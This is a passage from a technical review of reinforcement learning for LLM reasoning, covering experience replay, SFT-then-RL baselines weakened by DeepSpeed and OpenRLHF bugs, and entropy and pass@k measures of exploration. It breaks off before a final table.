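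These are peak scores, and the paper reports only one random seed. FreshPER also makes three rounds of updates for every one in on-policy RL. This comparison is reasonable when collecting data takes up most of the training time, as it does for search, where it can take more than 70%.

Ma and colleagues attribute the difference between FreshPER and ordinary prioritised replay to age decay alone, but the ordinary version also reweights samples to offset the uneven sampling, and default FreshPER does not. A test of different decay rates gives clearer evidence. On Sokoban, the peak score was 2.30 at $\tau = 500$, 1.50 at 1,000 and −0.90 at 1,500. On FrozenLake, a navigation game, 1,000 worked best. The best rate depends on the task, perhaps because models change at different speeds.

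They also advise changing three common settings when training with replay.

- Limit each advantage to the range from −0.2 to 0.2. Their software's default limit of 20 has almost no effect, and with replay it often made training diverge.
- Remove the KL penalty. Old trajectories may already be far from the reference model, so the penalty suppresses useful updates on them.
- Remove the entropy bonus. The buffer already supplies variety, and with the bonus as well, the model became too random.

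With the usual normalisation, advantages are typically around 1 in size, so the first change cuts most updates to about a fifth. This may help for the same reason as shaping in ExGRPO, which also makes each update on old data smaller. Ma and colleagues worked out these settings on FrozenLake with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, then used them for both the baseline and replay on their other tasks at that size, which could have put the baseline at a disadvantage. Their search experiment with the 7-billion-parameter model kept the defaults, and ExGRPO keeps a small entropy bonus, so the advice may not apply to larger models.

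Storing a model instead of its answers is another way to deal with staleness. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proposes EAPO, which keeps the finished model from an earlier run. As the new model generates each token, EAPO compares the probabilities that the two models assign to it. If the finished model's probability is much lower, EAPO discards the token and samples a replacement from the finished model. It does this for one rollout in 16 and only for the first 60 steps.

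The finished model responds to what the new model has just written, so its guidance always fits the current attempt. EAPO has to run a second model during sampling, though checking 20 tokens at a time reduces the extra computation. Like RLEP, EAPO needs a completed training run before it can start.

### Why most buffers leave out failures

ExGRPO and RLEP replay only successes. FreshPER stores all attempts, but when the reward is 1 or 0, a failure gets a priority of only about $\epsilon$, so it is replayed much less often than a success.

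Old failures can mislead training. Suppose a buffer holds all the rollouts from a time when the model solved a problem 20% of the time, and it now solves the problem 60% of the time. Compared with the current average, a stored success has an advantage of +0.4 and a stored failure −0.6. The average advantage of the stored rollouts is then

$$0.2 \times 0.4 - 0.8 \times 0.6 = -0.4.$$

This average is always zero in a fresh group, but here it is negative, so replaying the whole collection mostly makes the model less likely to write its old text. The lost probability has to go to other text, and the stored data don't show which text would be better. Without an importance ratio, training also keeps pushing against a failure long after the model has stopped making that mistake.

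Arnal and colleagues analyse this problem in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They subtract an adjustable baseline from each reward and show that training on old data is guaranteed to improve the model if the baseline is below the average reward of the model that produced the data. In the example, the baseline is 0.6 and the average reward is 0.2, so the guarantee doesn't apply. A lower baseline gives more weight to successes and less to failures. Storing only successes removes failures entirely, so every stored reward is 1 and no advantage can be negative.

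A proper importance ratio would reduce the harm, since an old failure loses its weight once the model no longer tends to write it. But it would also remove most of the benefit, because the failures that keep their weight are ones the model still makes, and new rollouts will include those. Hard problems also produce plenty of new failures. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* makes a similar argument for training on assisted rollouts only when they are correct and taking failures only from the model's own attempts.

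There is also some direct evidence for replaying only successes. Zhang and colleagues added failed answers to RLEP's replay and found no measurable improvement. They think errors vary too much between models and stages of training for one model's old mistakes to help another.

Even so, some failures may be worth keeping. When every attempt in a group gets the same reward, *R3* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) restores the signal by adding stored successes if all the attempts failed, or stored failures if they all succeeded. The stored failures let the model keep learning from problems it has just solved eight times out of eight, which ExGRPO would retire. But the model has the least left to learn from such problems, so the restored signal may not help much.

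### Storing lessons instead of solutions

Showing the model one of its old failures can also be useful. R3 selects problems on which the model's average reward has been low and puts a failed attempt into the prompt, with instructions to work out what went wrong. The model then writes a new attempt. R3 doesn't train the model to avoid the old text word for word, so the failure can't distort the update as it can in ordinary replay. Jiang and colleagues trained models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters this way.

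*Internalizing Meta-Experience into Memory for Guided Reinforcement Learning in Large Language Models* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces MEL, a method that trains a model on lessons it has written. MEL gives the model a correct and an incorrect attempt at the same problem. The model finds the step where they diverge, explains the error and states a general rule for problems of that kind. It then tries the problem again with this lesson in the prompt, and MEL keeps the lesson only if the new answer is right. An SFT loss then trains the model to write the lessons that passed.

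Some other systems store such lessons as text and look up relevant ones when the model faces a new problem. Huang and colleagues object that the collection keeps growing and makes every prompt longer. Training the lessons into the model avoids this. Huang and colleagues report pass@1 gains of 3.9% to 4.7% across models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, so the evidence extends a little beyond the usual model sizes.

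MEL checks each lesson by having the model retry the same problem, which is a weaker test than it seems. MEL needs both a right and a wrong attempt, so it works only on problems the model can already solve sometimes. If the model solves a problem half the time, a useless lesson will pass the check about half the time. The lesson also draws on the correct attempt and may give away part of the answer. If it does, success on the retry doesn't show that the general rule works. Testing the lesson on a different problem of the same kind would be better.

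Training also differs from use, because the model learns to write a lesson with both attempts in view, but a user gives it only the problem. The training therefore helps only if learning to explain an error makes the model less likely to commit it. This could happen, but it relies on indirect transfer, much as PrefixRL relies on transfer from the end of a solution to its beginning.

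## The case for imitating first and reinforcing afterwards

Expert solutions can also be used before RL instead of during it, as in the older recipe of SFT followed by RL. Most papers on mixed-policy training report that their methods beat this recipe. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, which Alexis Limozin and colleagues at ETH Zürich published in April 2026, reports that two bugs in widely used training software had weakened the SFT baselines. With both fixed, SFT followed by RL had a higher average score in mathematics than any mixed-policy method in the comparison.

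They argue that mixed methods stall on hard problems because the model has to learn new reasoning while most of its own attempts still fail, so the RL part of each update carries little information. If SFT comes first, RL starts from a model that already succeeds often. In their runs, Qwen2.5-Math-7B got more than 80% of its training attempts right when RL began, and Llama-3.1-8B got about 60%. With the mixed methods LUFFY and ReLIFT, Llama never got above 30% in 500 steps. Part of the head start is probably recall, because the model had already trained on a solution to each problem three times during SFT, but scores on unseen problems also rose.

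### Gradients that never reached the optimizer

SFT updates the model on one batch of solutions at a time, here 64. A GPU often lacks the memory to process that many long solutions together, so the software splits the batch into micro-batches. For each micro-batch, it computes a gradient, which gives the direction to change each parameter. It then updates the model once, using the sum of these gradients.

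The optimizer is the routine that turns this total into new parameter values. The usual one, Adam, keeps two running averages for every parameter, which take up a lot of memory for a model with seven billion parameters. DeepSpeed, an open-source library for training large models, can keep these averages in the computer's main memory to free space on the GPU, but it then has to copy the gradients there too. After a code change in September 2024, it copied the gradients only for the first micro-batch.

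Suppose a batch has four micro-batches whose gradients for one parameter are 2, −1, 3 and 4. The total should be 8, but if only the first gradient arrives, the optimizer uses 2.

According to the paper's main text, only the first micro-batch's gradient survived, but according to the abstract, the intermediate ones were lost. DeepSpeed's published repaired code fits the abstract better. Just before each update, the software adds the stored gradient to the last micro-batch's gradient, so the optimizer would have received 2 + 4 = 6. On this reading, a batch of two micro-batches would have lost nothing, and the damage would have grown with the number of micro-batches.

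Either way, training left out much of the data. For example, with four micro-batches per batch and three passes through the data, reshuffled each time, 42% of the solutions never influence the model if only the first micro-batch counts, and 12.5% never do if the first and last count. The missing data probably did more harm than the smaller gradient total. Adam divides each parameter's update by the typical size of its recent gradients, so gradients that are always too small still produce steps of about the usual size, but gradients computed from a fraction of the batch are noisier.

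The mistake came from an earlier repair, DeepSpeed's *Fix gradient accumulation for Z2+offload*, which corrected a counter that numbered the micro-batches of the first batch from 1 to 4 and those of later batches from 0 to 3, but also broke the copying. According to Limozin's repair, DeepSpeed's *Fix zero 1 and 2 CPU-offloaded gradient norm*, someone had already pointed out the problem in a comment on the earlier change. The mistake was easy to miss because training still ran and the model still improved. The clearest sign was an unusually small gradient, which a developer would notice only by comparing it with another program's.

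DeepSpeed's maintainers accepted the repair, which supports the diagnosis but not any particular estimate of the damage to test scores. Another developer later found a related fault in the same part of the code. DeepSpeed's *Fix ZeRO-1/2 CPU-offloaded gradient loss with multiple backward() per step* describes a setting in which the software kept only the last gradient of each step.

### An average of averages

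The second mistake is in OpenRLHF, the framework Yan and colleagues used for SFT. SFT minimises a loss, which is high when the model gives the expert's tokens low probability. The loss for a batch should be the average over all its tokens, but OpenRLHF averaged within each part of the batch and then averaged the results.

Suppose one part has 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 1.0, and the other has 4,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.5. The correct figure is

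$$\frac{1000 \times 1.0 + 4000 \times 0.5}{5000} = 0.6,$$

but the average of the two averages is 0.75. Each token in the shorter part then counts four times as much as each token in the longer one. Long solutions, which are often the ones to harder problems, lose influence. The repair is to add up the losses and the token counts across the whole batch before dividing.

The formula comes from pretraining code, where it is harmless because developers pack text into blocks of equal length, so both ways of averaging give the same answer. Worked solutions vary in length, so in SFT the two averages almost always differ. Two blog posts had described this kind of mistake in October 2024.

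Limozin and colleagues measured the effect of each fault by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B by SFT with neither, one or both repaired. They also trained it in verl, a framework that doesn't use DeepSpeed. The scores below are averages over MMLU-Pro and the five usual mathematics benchmarks other than Minerva, with the standard deviation across three random seeds.

| SFT version | Average score |
|---|---|
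| Both faults present | 48.3 ± 0.8 |
| Averaging repaired | 49.1 ± 0.9 |
| Optimizer repaired | 53.4 ± 0.4 |
| Both repaired | 54.0 ± 0.2 |
| Separate version in verl | 53.8 ± 0.1 |

The optimizer bug accounts for nearly all of the lost points. Fixing the averaging added 0.8 points by itself and 0.6 on top of the optimizer fix, but three seeds are too few to be confident of gains that small. The fixed version's match with verl is good evidence that it works as intended, since the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

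The faults explain only part of the published baseline's weakness. The SFT scores that Yan and colleagues published average 44.4 on these six tests, about four points below the version with both faults. Fixing the faults accounts for 5.7 of the 9.6 points between the published baseline and the corrected one. Some of the rest may come from shorter training. Yan and colleagues list 64,000 expert traces for their SFT baseline, whereas three passes through the data come to about 138,000. But they list 135,000 for SFT followed by RL, and that baseline was weak too. If their batches were split into more micro-batches, the optimizer fault would also have lowered their scores more.

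### Why the baselines suffered and the new methods did not

Yan and colleagues ran SFT in OpenRLHF with DeepSpeed, but built LUFFY in verl. The optimizer fault therefore lowered the scores of SFT but did not affect LUFFY. It also lowered the scores of SFT followed by RL, because the RL stage started from a badly trained model. ReLIFT's baseline was trained in Llama-Factory, which can also run on DeepSpeed, while ReLIFT itself runs in verl.

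The separation is less clear for the averaging fault. verl also had this fault until November 2025, so it could have slightly lowered the mixed-policy methods' results in the original papers. Limozin and colleagues corrected it in their own versions of LUFFY and ReLIFT.

The strength of the evidence also varies by paper. It is strongest for LUFFY, whose setup is known, and for Prefix-RFT, which took its SFT scores from the LUFFY paper. ReLIFT's exact configuration isn't public, and the HPT paper doesn't describe its SFT setup, so Limozin and colleagues assume that both had the same problem. They also list several other methods, including CHORD, whose baselines may need checking, but they don't show that any of those baselines are wrong.

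SRFT also had a weak SFT baseline, but because of its training settings rather than a software fault. Fu and colleagues trained the baseline with a tenth of the learning rate used in the LUFFY paper and batches twice as large. When Limozin and colleagues repeated SFT in verl, it averaged 48.3 on the same six tests with those settings and 53.8 with the LUFFY settings. SRFT's published scores on these tests average 55.9, so its lead over SFT shrinks from 7.6 points to 2.1. New methods usually get more tuning than their baselines, and here a poor choice of learning rate lowered the baseline's score about as much as both software faults together.

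The corrected baseline doesn't have the opposite advantage, at least in its first stage, because Limozin and colleagues took their SFT settings from the LUFFY and ReLIFT papers.

### The corrected comparison

Limozin and colleagues ran the full recipe three times, with new seeds for both stages. Each run made three passes through about 46,000 DeepSeek-R1 solutions and then did 500 steps of RL on the same problems. The table gives averages on the usual six mathematics benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Training compute is in units of $10^{19}$ arithmetic operations.

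| Method | Average score | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, corrected | 52.2 | 2.4 |
| SFT, then 50 steps of RL | 55.6 | 3.6 |
| SFT, then 500 steps of RL | 57.0 | 14.5 |
| SRFT, published | 53.2 | |
| HPT, published | 52.7 | |
| Prefix-RFT, published | 51.8 | |
| LUFFY, published | 50.1 | |
| LUFFY, reproduced | 46.3 | 6.7 |
| ReLIFT, reproduced | 48.8 | 8.8 |

SFT followed by RL scores 3.8 points higher than the best published mixed-policy result, and its average varied by only 0.3 between seeds. However, SRFT scored about a point higher on AMC, and HPT scored two points higher on Minerva. SFT alone scores higher than LUFFY's published result but not SRFT's or HPT's.

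The second stage added 4.8 points here and 4.1 in the original LUFFY paper. RL therefore helped about as much after the faulty SFT as after the corrected one, and nearly all of the difference between the two studies existed before RL began.

SRFT's published score of 53.2 may also be too high. Lv and colleagues' own version of SRFT scored far below it, so the lead over mixed-policy training could be larger than 3.8 points.

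The two reproductions are the weakest part of the comparison. Limozin and colleagues ran LUFFY and ReLIFT only once each, to save compute, and both scored lower than in their original papers. LUFFY was 3.8 points below its published average, and also below the 49.8 and 48.4 that two other groups got when they reran it. ReLIFT was about two points lower on the five tests for which it has published scores. The cause could be the newer version of verl, the corrected averaging or some detail missing from the reproduction. Running the original LUFFY model through the new tests would show whether the drop came from training or from testing.

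LUFFY is still nearly seven points behind even on its published score, but the reproduced scores shouldn't be used to measure the gap. The study also didn't include a run of on-policy RL without expert data, so it can't show whether LUFFY improves on that.

The RL settings differed too. The second stage used a looser upper clipping limit (0.28 instead of 0.2) and no entropy bonus, while the reproduced LUFFY kept its original settings. These choices may account for some of the 4.8 points gained from RL, but they can't have affected the SFT score of 52.2.

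### The cost of the second stage

The recipe's highest score and lowest compute use come from different runs, although the abstract describes it as both better and more compute-efficient. The low-compute run has only 50 steps of RL, at five times the usual learning rate. It uses 55% of LUFFY's compute and scores 55.6. The full run uses more than twice LUFFY's compute, if we apply the paper's formula to all 500 steps. The formula counts 6 operations per parameter for each SFT token and 8 for each rollout token, because the model has to generate rollouts before training on them.

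That formula also shows why SFT takes little compute. Training on one expert solution of 4,200 tokens takes a single pass, while one problem in RL takes eight rollouts of about that length, with more compute per token. Three passes of SFT over the whole collection take about as much compute as 100 steps of RL.

The short run is the more useful result for developers. After 50 steps, the model has trained on only 6,400 of the 46,000 problems but has achieved about 70% of the improvement from 500 steps. LUFFY takes less training time only when compared with the full second stage.

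### Llama, where mixing should have helped most

Mixed-policy training falls furthest behind SFT followed by RL on Llama-3.1-8B, although a weak model has the most to gain from expert help. On five mathematics benchmarks, corrected SFT averaged 33.9 and SFT followed by RL averaged 43.7. The best mixed-policy method, HPT, averaged 21.5 in its published results. LUFFY and ReLIFT scored 14.4 and 15.6 when reproduced.

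Limozin and colleagues attribute the size of the gap to pretraining. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's pretraining included a great deal of mathematics, so even its early rollouts are sometimes right. Llama's included little, so it has to learn most of its mathematical reasoning from the expert solutions.

The prompts differed between studies. Earlier papers gave Llama a simplified prompt because it couldn't follow the long instructions written for Qwen. Llama could follow them after a sound SFT stage, so Limozin and colleagues used the long prompt throughout. This may have hurt their runs of LUFFY and ReLIFT, which start from the untrained model. But SRFT, Prefix-RFT and HPT used the simplified prompt and still scored only between 16.2 and 21.5, so the prompt can't explain a gap of 22 points.

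### Order or amount

These results show that the two-stage recipe beats the mixed-policy methods as published, but not that imitation has to come first, because the recipe also contains far more imitation. SFT makes about 2,150 updates on expert text, with a peak learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ and full weight on every token. LUFFY makes 1,000 updates at $10^{-6}$, a fiftieth of that rate, with one expert trace in every eight and a weight of at most 0.25 on each expert token. LUFFY's imitation may be too weak for the model to learn what the expert knows.

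HPT's results fit this explanation, since HPT uses full-strength SFT and did best of the mixed-policy methods on Llama. Limozin and colleagues also point to the HPT paper's ablations, in which plain SFT on the expert's solutions did at least as well as an off-policy RL loss.

They accept that mixed-policy methods might reach similar scores with enough steps. This looks doubtful for LUFFY, because longer training barely raised its score. Stronger imitation seems more promising than longer training. A fair test would train a mixed-policy method on the same number of expert tokens as the two-stage recipe, at the same learning rate, and change only the order.

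Nobody in this comparison tried mixed-policy training after a sound SFT stage. Limozin and colleagues say it might help, and that earlier researchers had little reason to try it because they were presenting single-stage alternatives. Limozin and colleagues tested two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and trained them only on mathematics. SFT followed by RL came second to SRFT on the tests outside mathematics.

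### Why PrefixRL found the opposite

Setlur and colleagues found that SFT followed by RL performed much worse than PrefixRL, in which the model finishes partial solutions. Each study used SFT for a different purpose, so the results contradict each other less than they seem to.

| | Corrected baselines | PrefixRL's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Traces for SFT | About 46,000 | 1,000, one per problem |
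| Writer of the traces | DeepSeek-R1 | In the main runs, the model itself |
| Problems | Those DeepSeek-R1 solved within 8,192 tokens | Those Llama failed 512 times in a row |
| Model before this SFT | Base model | Model that already wrote long reasoning |

The last row matters most because Setlur and colleagues fine-tuned Llama for five passes on OpenThoughtsV3, a public collection of reasoning traces, before any of their experiments. Every Llama run in their paper therefore follows an SFT stage, including PrefixRL and the run they call standard RL. Their "SFT+RL" baseline adds a second, much smaller round of SFT before RL. For Llama, PrefixRL is thus a form of the two-stage recipe with a different second stage.

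The two papers can both be right, because a base model may gain a great deal from imitating tens of thousands of expert solutions, while a model that has already done so gains little from imitating 1,000 of its own solutions. The second round of imitation also seems to do harm, as Setlur and colleagues report that it narrowed the range of answers, although it raised pass@1.

The source of the traces is a weaker explanation. One would expect DeepSeek-R1's traces to be worth more than a model's own, because a model's own solutions don't contain steps it never takes. But Setlur and colleagues also ran the comparison for Llama with traces from Qwen3-4B, which is stronger than Llama, and PrefixRL kept its advantage. That comparison still used few traces and a model that had already been through SFT, which points to the number of traces or the starting model rather than the source, although Qwen3-4B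 is a much weaker teacher than DeepSeek-R1.

Difficulty may also contribute. If SFT uses a single solution to a problem the model almost never solves, the model can learn to recite that solution without learning a method it could use elsewhere. With 46,000 problems of varied difficulty, the same techniques appear in many solutions, and memorising each solution separately is harder. Neither paper varies difficulty while keeping the number of traces fixed, so the size of this effect is unknown.

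Setlur and colleagues don't name the SFT software in their training settings, so the DeepSpeed fault could have weakened PrefixRL's baseline too. But the baseline's narrow range of answers looks more like the result of overfitting to a small set of traces than of an optimizer skipping most of them.

The studies agree about LUFFY. Setlur and colleagues also tested it, after trying three values of its shaping parameter, and PrefixRL beat it by more than ten points on held-out competition problems. Someone could settle the remaining question by collecting the problems that the corrected SFT model still fails and comparing ordinary RL with PrefixRL on them. Such problems would remain after any amount of imitation, and Setlur and colleagues designed PrefixRL for them.

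### Replay and the corrected baselines

The correction matters less for replay methods, which need no expert. The corrected baseline depends on 46,000 solutions from a much stronger model, so comparing replay with it would mostly measure the value of those solutions. The fair comparison for replay is on-policy RL on the same problems, which neither fault affects because it has no SFT stage. The correction therefore doesn't change ExGRPO's small lead over on-policy RL.

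The ExGRPO paper's comparisons with SFT are invalid because it reports the same SFT scores as the LUFFY paper. ExGRPO's score of 48.3 is about nine points below the corrected score for SFT followed by RL. A developer who has good expert solutions would do better to start with SFT and could then use replay in the RL stage.

It is not yet known whether replay would still help at that point. In the closest experiment, Zhan and colleagues started from a LUFFY model and got only a small gain from replay. A model that solves 80% of its training problems has fewer rare successes to save, and ExGRPO would soon remove many of those problems from its buffer, so any gains from replay would have to come from the hard problems that remain.

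## Whether these methods widen the search for solutions

Most of the scores compared so far measure how often a single attempt succeeds. A method can raise them by making a model more reliable on problems it already solves, without helping it solve any new ones. Papers on expert traces and replay often claim that their methods also help models solve new problems. They call this exploration, but they use the word for three different things.

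### Three meanings of exploration

Token entropy is the easiest to measure, because the training software can log it at every step, but it is only loosely related to problem solving. Even a low average of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 100 nats over a solution of 10,000 tokens, as much as 144 coin flips, so two such solutions can still differ in many places. An even choice between two ways of solving the problem adds only 0.69 nats to that total, or 0.00007 per token. Average entropy therefore can't distinguish a model that varies its wording from one that varies its approach.

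Researchers can also count the different strategies a model uses across many attempts at one problem. This is closer to what most people mean by exploration, but someone has to decide which solutions share a strategy, and the count may include strategies that don't work.

The third meaning is the set of problems the model can solve if it gets many attempts, which pass@k measures. Suppose one model solves each of two problems half the time, while another always solves the first and never the second. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. With eight attempts per problem, the first model's pass@8 is $1-0.5^8$, or 99.6%, while the second model's is still 50%. (The avg@32 scores in earlier comparisons estimate pass@1 and contain no information about pass@32.)

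A model may do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, it can get a perfect pass@k with no variety if it has one reliable strategy for each problem, or try five different strategies on each problem and still have a pass@k of zero if they all fail.

### Whether RL adds solvable problems

In 2025, Yue, Chen and colleagues argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) mostly makes models more likely to produce solutions the base model could already sample. They compared models before and after RLVR, increasing the number of attempts allowed per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and, with enough attempts, solved more problems. On this view, RLVR makes a model more reliable but narrows the range of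 problems it can solve.

*ProRL*, also from 2025, reports the opposite after much longer training. Its developers periodically reset the reference model that limits how far training can move the policy. The trained model beat its base model in pass@k, including on some problems that the base model failed however many attempts it made. Both results could be right, since a long run designed to preserve variety may have a different outcome from a short run that loses it early.

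More recent results also vary with the model and algorithm. In *The Past Is Not Past*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured pass@128 on five mathematics benchmarks before and after training.

| Model | Before training | After GRPO | After DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 75.4 | 74.2 | 80.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 75.7 | 81.4 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.6 | 78.0 | 80.2 |

RL raised the average in five of six cases, which is evidence against a general rule that it shrinks the set of problems a model can solve. But on AIME 2024, Qwen3-1.7B solved 20 of the 30 problems at least once before training and only 14 after GRPO. Liu and colleagues also limited answers to 3,072 tokens for the mathematics model and 7,168 for the other two, so some of the gain may come from learning to finish within the limit.

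When k is large, a model can also reach the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. If each attempt were a uniform random guess, 128 attempts would include the right answer 12% of the time, and 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. Real guesses aren't uniform, but a base model whose answers vary widely can still benefit from luck, so part of its advantage at very large k may not reflect reasoning ability.

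Which problems the base model "can't solve" also depends on how many attempts it gets, because a language model gives almost every text some probability. For example, Llama-3.1-8B failed each of PrefixRL's training problems 512 times but solved it after further sampling. Learning to solve those problems reliably expands the set of problems the model can solve in 512 attempts, but not the set it can solve with unlimited attempts. The distinction hardly matters to a developer, since a solution that takes thousands of attempts to find is of little use.

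### Why training lowers entropy

Cui, Zhang and colleagues traced the fall in entropy to a correlation in their 2025 paper *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. Entropy falls when the tokens with high advantages are also the ones the model already favours. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, derive a similar result for a small on-policy update, on the assumption that changing one token's probability doesn't interfere with the updates to others:

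$$\Delta H \;\propto\; -\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\pi(a)\,A(a)\,(\log\pi(a)+H)\big].$$

Here $\pi(a)$ is the probability of token $a$, $A(a)$ is its advantage and $H$ is the current entropy at that position. The last bracket is positive for tokens with probability above $e^{-H}$ and negative for less likely ones. At an entropy of 0.25, this threshold is 0.78. The signs of the bracket and the advantage together give four cases.

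| | Likely token | Rare token |
|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| Negative advantage | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

Suppose a model starts a problem with method A 80% of the time and succeeds on 60% of those attempts. It uses method B the rest of the time and succeeds on 30% of those. The average success rate is 54%, so A has an advantage of +0.06 and B of −0.24. Training therefore makes A more likely and B less likely, which lowers the entropy, until the model always uses A. This is best for pass@1 on this problem, which rises to 60%, but it does harm if the model carries its preference for A over to another problem that only B can solve.

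A competent model's likely tokens tend to be good ones, so the two cases that lower entropy usually dominate. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added up the estimated entropy change from each token while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B (*Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*). The total was strongly negative for the first 50 steps, as entropy fell from 0.25 towards zero.

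They saw this both with eight updates per batch of rollouts and with one, so stale data can't be the whole cause. Petrenko and colleagues found a bigger difference. In their runs, models trained with GRPO lost nearly 90% of their entropy, while those trained with RLOO, a related algorithm used with one update per batch, lost considerably less. Their explanation for the remaining loss, which also fits Xu and colleagues' result, is that even fully on-policy training makes a model more certain if it already tends to produce what is rewarded, as a mathematics model does on mathematics problems.

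Clipping also affects entropy. Xu and colleagues found that the upper limit mostly blocks updates that would raise entropy, while the lower limit mostly blocks updates that would reduce it. This explains why DAPO's looser upper limit helps to keep entropy up.

Some of the collapse may come from rounding. Training software often stores log-probabilities in a 16-bit format called bfloat16. Petrenko and colleagues prove that this biases the computed importance ratio upwards, so rollouts reach the upper limit too often and the lower limit too seldom. The average bias looks too small to matter much. For a token with a log-probability of −10, it is roughly 0.03%, although individual errors can be several percent. When they used more precise rounding and a different 16-bit format for training, DAPO's entropy rose in a task where it had previously collapsed. They made both changes in the same run,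 so we can't tell from it how much each contributed.

### Higher entropy does not always mean more solved problems

Xu and colleagues' own method, OPEFO, scales up the updates that raise entropy and scales down those that lower it until the two cancel. If the falls in a batch total 3 and the rises total 1, OPEFO multiplies the falls by 0.5 and the rises by 1.5, so that each totals 1.5. Their comparison on AIME 2024 is useful because it includes entropy, average accuracy and pass@k.

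| Training | Entropy | Average accuracy | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, eight updates per batch | Near zero | 26.7 | 59.8 |
| GRPO, one update per batch | Near zero | 32.6 | 61.3 |
| Entropy bonus | Surges after about 400 steps | 31.7 | 50.1 |
| Looser upper clipping limit | Partly preserved, unsteady | 30.5 | 57.7 |
| OPEFO | Steady | 34.5 | 62.4 |

The entropy bonus kept the model's choices varied but lowered pass@32 by about ten points compared with GRPO, whose entropy had collapsed. Reducing the updates per batch from eight to one raised average accuracy by six points with no visible effect on entropy. OPEFO did best on every measure, though its 1.1-point lead in pass@32 over one-update GRPO is well within the noise. The entropy-bonus model scored 46.9 at pass@8 but 43.9 at pass@16. These scores can't come from a single set of attempts, because extra attempts never remove a success.

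There is better evidence that entropy helps with later training. Petrenko and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics and then on AppWorld, a benchmark in which a model completes everyday tasks by operating apps. Models that lost their entropy during GRPO training in the first stage learned much less in the second than models trained with DAPO or with REPO, a method that gives extra credit to rare tokens in correct rollouts. The same happened when they reversed the order of the tasks. Runs with higher entropy throughout training also reached higher accuracy, more clearly on AppWorld than in mathematics, but those runs used different algorithms, so entropy may not be the cause.

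Claims about expert traces and replay conflict. Yan and colleagues took LUFFY's higher entropy as a sign of exploration, while Zhan and colleagues deliberately replay each problem's lowest-entropy solution in ExGRPO and still beat on-policy RL. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* reports that SFT followed by RL had the best average score in mathematics, with entropy roughly constant during the RL stage. So neither high nor rising entropy is necessary for good scores.

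Response length is also a poor sign of exploration. The ReLIFT paper interprets its model's increasingly long answers as more thorough reasoning, but in Limozin and colleagues' runs, the RL stage shortened Qwen's answers from about 5,000 tokens to 3,700 while accuracy improved. Llama's answers grew towards the length limit under LUFFY and ReLIFT, but few were correct.

### The pass@k evidence for prefixes

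SFT before RL can also narrow the range of solutions a model tries. When Setlur and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,000 of its own solutions and then ran RL, entropy fell as low as 0.01. Pass@1 improved at first, but pass@64 began to fall after about 100 RL steps. Limozin and colleagues used 46,000 expert solutions and saw no fall in entropy like this, so the small number of solutions may have caused it.

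PrefixRL kept most of its entropy, and its lead over the baselines grew with the number of attempts, k. On AIME 2025, the lead was 18 points at k = 8 and 28 points, or about eight of the 30 problems, at k = 64. If training had only made the model more reliable on problems the baselines could occasionally solve, the gap would have closed as k increased.

The pattern was similar on the training problems, where PrefixRL's pass@32 kept rising while the baselines levelled off with equal compute. Ordinary RL improved results on a small group of problems, probably those it happened to solve early on, and left results on most of the others unchanged. PrefixRL improved results on many more. The model had learned from correct solutions to all the training problems, so the AIME results are stronger evidence that it can solve new ones.

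### Replay that preserves alternatives

ExGRPO and RLEP replay old solutions and reward the model for them again, which may make it favour a few of them more strongly. *DyJR* (Dynamic Jensen-Shannon Replay, 2026) uses old solutions only to keep the model from losing the ability to find alternatives it could recently find.

1. The model writes eight rollouts for each of 512 problems, and GRPO trains on them as usual.
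2. After the update, DyJR stores some of the correct rollouts, with the probability the model gave each token when it wrote them. The quota is 20% of all rollouts for the first 20 steps and 5% afterwards.
3. It fills the quota from the problems with the highest success rates first, and it deletes each rollout after eight steps.
4. Once the buffer is large enough, each step also draws 512 stored rollouts. These receive no advantage, only a penalty for changes in their probability.

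Let $u$ be a token's current probability divided by its stored one. The penalty for that token is

$$f(u)=u\log u-(u+1)\log\frac{u+1}{2},$$

a version of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of the distance between two distributions. It is zero at $u=1$ and grows in either direction. Differentiating by the log-probability gives $u\log\frac{2u}{u+1}$, which shows how strongly the penalty pulls the token back. If its probability has halved, the upward pull is 0.20. The pull peaks at about 0.23, when some 30% of the probability is left, and drops to 0.04 when only 1% is left. If the probability has doubled, there is a downward pull of 0.58.

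The penalty can therefore lower the probability the model assigns to a stored success, which ordinary replay of successes would never do. It also does little to bring back a solution the model has almost stopped producing, which is a good reason to use recent rollouts while the model still produces alternatives.

The main experiment trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 14,000 hard problems from OpenR1-Math-220k. The scores below are averages on six mathematics benchmarks, most of them recent competitions, over three training runs.

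| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 29.8 |
| RLEP | 31.8 ± 0.2 |
| ExGRPO | 32.6 ± 0.2 |
| DyJR | 34.1 ± 0.3 |

Two other baselines were run once each. DAPO scored 30.8, and DPH-RL, which uses a similar penalty but measures distance from a fixed model, scored 31.3. On the smaller Qwen3-1.7B-Base, DyJR scored 19.5 and GRPO 17.3. The comparison also provides a test of ExGRPO by a group other than the one that developed it, and ExGRPO led GRPO by 2.8 points across repeated runs.

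Most of DyJR's gain seems to come from what it stores. With the same buffer size and age limit, the scores were as follows.

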